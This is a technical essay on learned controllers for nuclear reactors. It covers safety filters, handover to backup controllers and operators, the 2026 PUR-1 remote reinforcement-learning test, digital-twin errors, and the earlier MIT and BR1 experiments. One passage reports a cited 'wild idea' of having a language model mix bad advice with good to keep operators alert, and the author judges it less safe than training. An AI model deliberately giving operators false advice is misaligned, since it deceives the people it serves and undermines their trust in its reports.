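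### Handing over control

When a filter rejects a command, the reactor still needs one, so a common plan is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. This fits Farber's view that machine-learning control has no track record of verifiable stability.

The system has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the reactor within limits. Suppose a conventional controller can always keep the axial offset within the 5-point band if it takes over at 4 points or less. If the offset can move half a point between checks and the reading can be wrong by 0.3, the switch has to happen when the reading reaches 3.2. Engineers also have to keep a backup PID loop matched to the current command. Otherwise it accumulates error while it isn't in control, and it may move the rods abruptly when it takes over.

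Operators are harder to verify as a backup. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that safe transfer of control between AI and human, in either direction, is the essential test for high levels of automation. They warn that the transfer can fail if the machine requests help too late or stops checking itself before the operator has fully taken over. It can also fail if the operator steps in without knowing the state of the plant or never finishes the takeover.

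That last failure has already happened without any AI. According to Mascherona and colleagues, a transfer of rod control from automatic to manual was left incomplete at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, and power rose too high within about 40 seconds. An assumption that operators will catch an error within ten minutes therefore seems to allow too much time.

Bye doubts that people can step in well after a long period of only watching, and asks whether skills will fade in operators who have only ever watched. One "wild idea" in the paper is to have a language model mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. Regular simulator practice and some hours each month with the learned controller switched off seem safer ways to maintain their skills.

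### Whether a good filter makes large errors tolerable

Controller B had a lower mean error than controller A but was the worse choice, because its error reached 12% in two of every 100 adjustments. A filter that caps every error at 3% would lower B's mean error to 0.55% and keep its worst error within the 5% limit, making B the better controller. If the filter is reliable, an owner can choose a network for its average performance.

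The filter will sometimes fail. B needs it about 15 times a year, so if it fails one time in 1,000, B breaks the limit about once in 68 years. Showing that failure rate takes 2,995 tests without a failure, as it would for any equipment, but the filter is simple and doesn't change when engineers retrain the network. An owner can therefore test the filter once and keep the evidence, but has to test each new network from the start. I think this is the best argument for filters. The argument fails if the condition that causes the network's error also makes the filter fail, for example because they share a sensor or a plant model.

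A counterargument is that frequent interventions themselves disturb the plant. In Beja-Battais and colleagues' ordinary runs, the check stepped in more than twice a day, but this did little harm because the optimiser supplied a better command. A cruder filter might reject a dilution and hand over to a backup that adds boron. Ten minutes later, when the plant looks normal, the network could take over again and command the same dilution. The rods and the boron system would then repeatedly reverse their actions, which can feed a xenon oscillation. Operators who hear two alarms a day also soon stop paying attention to them.

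This objection is serious for filters that freeze the rods or switch controllers, but weaker for filters that trim a target only as much as needed. Engineers can reduce the problem further by leaving the backup in charge for a minimum time and by training the network with the filter in place. They can also limit how often the filter may act. Interventions are more common than breaches, so their rate is easier to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter acts less than once a month on average takes three months without an intervention, whereas showing that a controller fails less than once in ten years takes 30 years without a failure.

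## What experiments on real reactors have shown

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue University announced that computers in Idaho had adjusted the power of a working reactor in Indiana. An ordinary control loop adjusted the power at first, and a reinforcement-learning model later took part. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes this as a first. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it a first for the United States. The test showed that the computers, the network and the control rod can work together. Nobody seems to have published the learned model's errors, so the test shows very little about how often it makes large ones.

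The reactor, PUR-1, sits in a pool of water at Purdue and has run since 1962. It produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. The NRC licensed its all-digital control system on 1 April 2019, as POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* reports. This was the first such licence in the country, and it makes PUR-1 a natural place to test computer control. The reactor's supervisor says that the old instruments gave the power to within perhaps 5%, while the new ones show it to a fraction of a watt. (A finely divided reading can still be wrong if the instrument is badly calibrated.)

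### From Idaho to a rod in Indiana

The test linked three sites in a loop:

1. Instruments at PUR-1 measured the reactor's state and fed its digital twin, a computer model that live measurements keep in step with the reactor.
2. A Microsoft cloud site in Virginia connected the twin with Idaho.
3. Computers in Idaho calculated how an auxiliary rod should move, and a data platform called DeepLynx delivered the instruction.
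4. The rod moved, the power changed slightly, and the next readings started the loop again.

The aim was to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, which is much easier than load following. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand while the system made its adjustments.

It is hard to tell exactly what the learned part did. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the team made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside software simulating the reactor's physics. *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the model itself as simulating the physics. The laboratory's version is more plausible, because reinforcement learning normally produces a rule for choosing actions, and a simulator computes their effects. But it leaves open whether the model chose every rod movement, set a target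 for the ordinary loop or adjusted the loop's constants. Each of these roles would need different evidence. For example, a model that only adjusts a PID loop's constants within narrow ranges has far less opportunity to cause a large error than one that commands the rod.

The announcement does not give the power levels, the number of runs or the size of the errors. "Maintained steady reactor operation" could describe a single short run. To apply the 95/95 criterion, a regulator would need to know whether each of at least 59 independent runs stayed within a stated limit.

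### A related design at the same reactor

The US Department of Energy funds a separate Purdue project on PUR-1. In March 2023, the reactor's associate director, Chatzidakis (2023), gave the project's goal as "autonomous control" in his slides *Demonstrating Autonomous Control*. By July, Tsoukalas (2023) gave it as "semi-autonomous control" in *AI ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR 1*.

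The later design, described in Chatzidakis (2026), divides the work among several programs. One learned model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and others check for abnormal readings. Fixed rules then narrow the list of permitted rod movements. A transformer network forecasts the effect of each remaining movement. A fuzzy-logic system scores the forecasts, rejects any movement forecast to break a safety constraint, and picks the best of the rest.

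Even if the learned forecast is wrong, the final choice here is limited, because the rules have already removed the most drastic movements. But the safety check, like other predictive filters, is only as good as the forecast. The slides show load-following results as graphs, without error counts. Purdue's partner on the project, the University of New Mexico (2026), used reinforcement learning to train networks for a sodium-cooled microreactor of 1 to 10 megawatts, but tested them on a digital twin rather than a reactor.

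### What protected the reactor during the test

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) explains why a bad command from the twin could do little harm. The reactor shares its pool with a separate test rig. The reactor has three control rods and its own digital control system, which sends data out through a one-way link. The test rig has its own controller and an extra rod, made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container. The twin sends commands only to the test rig, so they can't reach the reactor's own rods.

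According to Tsoukalas, researchers had installed and tested this extra rod by May 2023. It appears to be the auxiliary rod used in the July demonstration. The rod works as a range limit, because the worst the program can do is move one small rod through its full travel. If the power still rose too far, the reactor's safety system could shut the reactor down. Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory said that "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say".

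This protection doesn't depend on the rod being harmless in every position, but engineers do need to know its reactivity worth, meaning how much reactivity it adds or removes as it moves. Theos and colleagues measured this by moving the rod in small steps, recording how fast the neutron count changed, and having an operator compensate with the reactor's own rods. They converted each rate of change into reactivity with the inhour equation:

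ρ = ℓ/*T* + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢ*T*)

Here *T* is the time in which power grows by a factor of *e*, ℓ is the prompt neutron lifetime, and the sum covers six groups of delayed neutrons, each with a share βᵢ and decay rate λᵢ. If power grows by 0.1% per second, *T* is about 1,000 seconds. With the paper's values for PUR-1, that corresponds to a reactivity of about 0.00008, or roughly 1% of the reactor's total delayed neutron share of 0.0075. The measurements become less certain beyond 30 centimetres of travel, because each step there changes the neutron count so little that detector noise hides much of the effect.

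The NRC's 2019 approval covered digital equipment that did the same job as the old analogue equipment, not a learned controller. Curtiss-Wright, which helped build the new system, reports in *Purdue University Moves into the Modern Age* that the design copied the 1962 one to simplify approval and kept the automatic shutdown.

Idaho National Laboratory says the July test aligned with NRC requirements because the new system worked alongside the reactor's safety controls and didn't replace them. That addresses protection, but not who was operating the controls, which include the auxiliary rod if the federal definition is read literally. The test was probably allowed because Purdue treated the rod as an experiment. Research reactors routinely allow experiments that change reactivity slightly, with a licensed operator at the console. A power company couldn't easily use the same reasoning for the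 rods that control its plant.

### How accurate the digital twin is

Theos and colleagues tested the whole twin while operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, and back to zero. The twin's estimate of power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, which narrowly met their target of more than 90% accuracy. They attribute the difference mainly to errors in the control rod worth curves and to errors that pass from one model to the next.

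An average error of 9.2% is much too large for a simulator that has to show whether a controller stays within 5% of its target. It matters less for a controller that reads the real power every second, because the controller can correct a wrong prediction at the next reading. The paper gives no percentiles or maximum for this test, so a reader can't tell whether the twin was usually off by 9% or usually close and occasionally far off.

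Measurements on the reactor also revealed errors that a comparison between two models would have missed. The table shows average differences for the parts of the twin that predict neutron flux, the density of neutrons passing through each part of the core. The researchers measured the real flux with more than 60 gold foils, which become radioactive in proportion to the neutrons that strike them.

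| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation against gold foils | 6.75% |
| Fast learned model against the detailed simulation | 3.62% |
| Fast learned model against gold foils | 17.81% |

The fast model learned from about 2,500 runs of the detailed simulation and reproduced it with an average error of 3.62%, although it was off by up to 70% in a few places where the flux was low. Against the foil measurements, its average error was about five times as large, which a test against the simulation alone would not have shown. The simulation's error against the foils and the fast model's error against the simulation don't simply add up to this larger error, partly because the foils sat at the edge of the core, while the comparison with the simulation covered the whole core.

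### Delays, noise and faulty position readings

PUR-1's control system works in cycles of one second, so the twin has one second to receive readings, calculate a result and deliver it. Chatzidakis (2025), in *Demonstrating Autonomous Control*, likewise asks for a control loop that runs at least once a second. Control systems for some test reactors are faster. The automatic control system for TREAT, an Idaho reactor that produces rapid bursts of power, was designed to update its rod command every millisecond.

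Encryption and transmission between PUR-1 and its twin took about 390 milliseconds on average for up to 2,000 signals, which leaves 610 milliseconds for everything else. The programs that estimate power and reactivity finished within that time throughout the test. The program that displays neutron flux in 3D sometimes didn't, mostly because rendering was slow. If a command takes another 390 milliseconds to return to the rod, only 220 milliseconds remain for the calculation. Delays on the longer July route through Virginia and Idaho don't appear in the paper.

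Average delay, like average error, is an incomplete measure. A loop that runs once a second has 86,400 deadlines a day. If the link is late once in 10,000 cycles, the controller misses about nine of them, even though the average delay stays near 390 milliseconds.

When readings fail to arrive, the twin can continue with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement. During a gap the filter relies on the prediction alone, so its estimate slowly drifts until measurements return. The filter also helps to detect faults by raising an alarm when a reading differs from the prediction by more than noise should explain. Theos and colleagues give the example of a threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At one check per second, that would produce about 180 false alarms an hour. This is presumably why they allow an extra margin and suggest counting alarms over time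 before concluding that something is wrong.

The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position caused problems that no simulator had included. Its readings were noisy enough to make the rod harder to control, and echoes from nearby objects occasionally produced a completely wrong position. The team moved the sensor and its target, and smoothed the readings with a moving average.

Smoothing delays the position readings. An average of the last five readings, taken one second apart, lags a moving rod by about two seconds. A network trained in a simulator with instant, exact positions might push the rod too far before any movement showed in the readings. Engineers had to build the rig to discover such delays and false echoes, which they could then add to the simulator.

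### The MIT rule for limiting reactivity

Computers had moved control rods in research reactors decades earlier. In the 1980s, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Draper Laboratory put MIT's 5-megawatt research reactor under closed-loop digital control. Their main contribution was a rule that limits reactivity so that the controller can always stop a power increase in time.

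The rule follows from the behaviour of delayed neutrons. If a rod changes reactivity at a rate *r*, and one averaged decay rate λ represents all the delayed neutrons, power grows at approximately this rate:

growth rate = (*r* + λρ)/(β − ρ)

When a rod goes in, *r* is negative. Power stops growing as soon as the rod removes reactivity at a rate of λρ, even though some positive reactivity remains. If the rod's fastest rate of removal is *R*, the controller can therefore stop the rise at once by reversing the rod, provided that

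ρ ≤ *R*/λ

Suppose the rod can remove 0.00005 of reactivity per second, λ is 0.1 per second and β is 0.0065. The limit on reactivity is then 0.0005. The table shows what happens, without temperature feedback, if the controller reverses the rod only when power reaches its target.

| Reactivity when the rod reverses | Time until power peaks | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 seconds | None |
| 0.001 | 10 seconds | About 4.5% |
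| 0.002 | 30 seconds | About 57% |

Doubling the reactivity from 0.001 to 0.002 makes the overshoot more than ten times larger. A controller that adds slightly too much reactivity may look fine in most tests, so reactivity is a good quantity to limit directly.

Applied strictly, the rule makes large power increases slow. A second version therefore allows more reactivity while power is well below the target, as long as there is time to remove the excess before power gets there. With a reactivity of 0.001 in the example, removing the excess takes 10 seconds and power grows by a factor of *e* in 55 seconds. Power would take about 12 seconds to reach the target from 80% of it but only about 6 seconds from 90%, so the rod has to start going in at about 83%.

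The MIT engineers used the rule both inside their own controller and as a supervisor over other controllers. When an experimental controller commanded a movement that would break the rule, the supervisor overrode it. This early safety filter let the team try unfamiliar control methods on a real reactor without first proving each one safe. In the tests, the reactor reached new power levels without appreciable overshoot. The NRC allowed closed-loop control only if the reactivity under the computer's control was limited. The reactor also kept its separate shutdown system.

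The rule needs an estimate of the present reactivity, which no instrument measures directly. If the estimate is too low, the supervisor allows too much reactivity. In the example, if the estimate is 0.0005 and the actual reactivity is 0.001, the controller will overshoot by about 4.5% while appearing to obey the rule.

### Fuzzy logic at Belgium's BR1

BR1, an air-cooled graphite reactor at the Belgian nuclear research centre in Mol, first ran in 1956. In 1995 researchers there began a project to control its power with fuzzy logic. A fuzzy controller uses rules such as "if power is a little low and rising slowly, withdraw the rod slightly". Because "a little low" is a matter of degree, several rules can apply at once, and the controller combines their outputs into one command.

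The Belgian team first tested the controller off-line, where its commands couldn't move any rods. They also built a model with water tanks to try out control rules without using the reactor. Later they ran tests with the controller in the loop. They attributed the slow progress partly to strict safety rules, which make it hard to introduce an unfamiliar method quickly, and partly to nuclear engineers' unease with the word "fuzzy".

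Running a new controller off-line beside the old one is also an easy way to look for large errors. At one command a second, a month of continuous operation gives about 2.6 million pairs of commands to compare, with no risk to the reactor. But the new controller's commands never reach the reactor, so the comparison can't show what the controller would do in states that only its own errors would lead to.

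| | MIT | BR1 | PUR-1 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum heat output | 5 megawatts | 4 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts |
| Source of the main control rule | Equations for the reactor | Rules that people wrote | An ordinary loop, then a reinforcement-learning model |
| Main outside protection | A limit on reactivity and the shutdown system | The reactor's safety system | A separate small rod and the safety system |

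People wrote the rules for the MIT and BR1 controllers, and a reviewer could read them. The experiments support automatic control and, at MIT, external limits on a controller. They provide no evidence about the rare errors of rules learned from data.

### What a small reactor leaves out

PUR-1 poorly represents the physics that makes load following hard in a power plant. A large plant produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 300,000 times as much as PUR-1. In an earlier experiment that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the surface of PUR-1's pool warmed by only about 0.2 °C an hour. In a power reactor, the fuel heats up by hundreds of degrees between zero and full power, and this changes the reactivity within seconds. Tuning a controller on PUR-1 would expose it to almost none of that feedback.

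Xenon is nearly absent too. The average neutron flux in PUR-1's fuel is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre per second, according to *Physics-informed neural network with transfer learning (TL-PINN) based on domain similarity measure*. At that flux, neutrons destroy xenon at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per second, and radioactive decay removes it at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per second. Absorption therefore accounts for only about 0.15% of xenon removal, compared with four-fifths in a power reactor. With so little absorption, xenon barely affects reactivity and can't set off oscillations. PUR-1 also has no turbine or steam system.

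MIT's 5-megawatt reactor is much closer to a power plant in this respect. Its neutron flux is high enough that operators have to compensate for xenon, and its temperature feedback is easier to measure. But its core is far too small to have the xenon oscillations of a large one, so experiments there couldn't show that a learned controller keeps the axial offset within its band.

Research reactors also run for limited hours. If one is available for 20 hours a week, a team could complete 59 one-hour runs in three weeks, which is enough for the 95/95 criterion if the runs are independent and none breaks a limit. The 2,995 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand would take almost three years. The 30 years of clean running needed to support a claim of less than one failure in ten years would take about 250 years.
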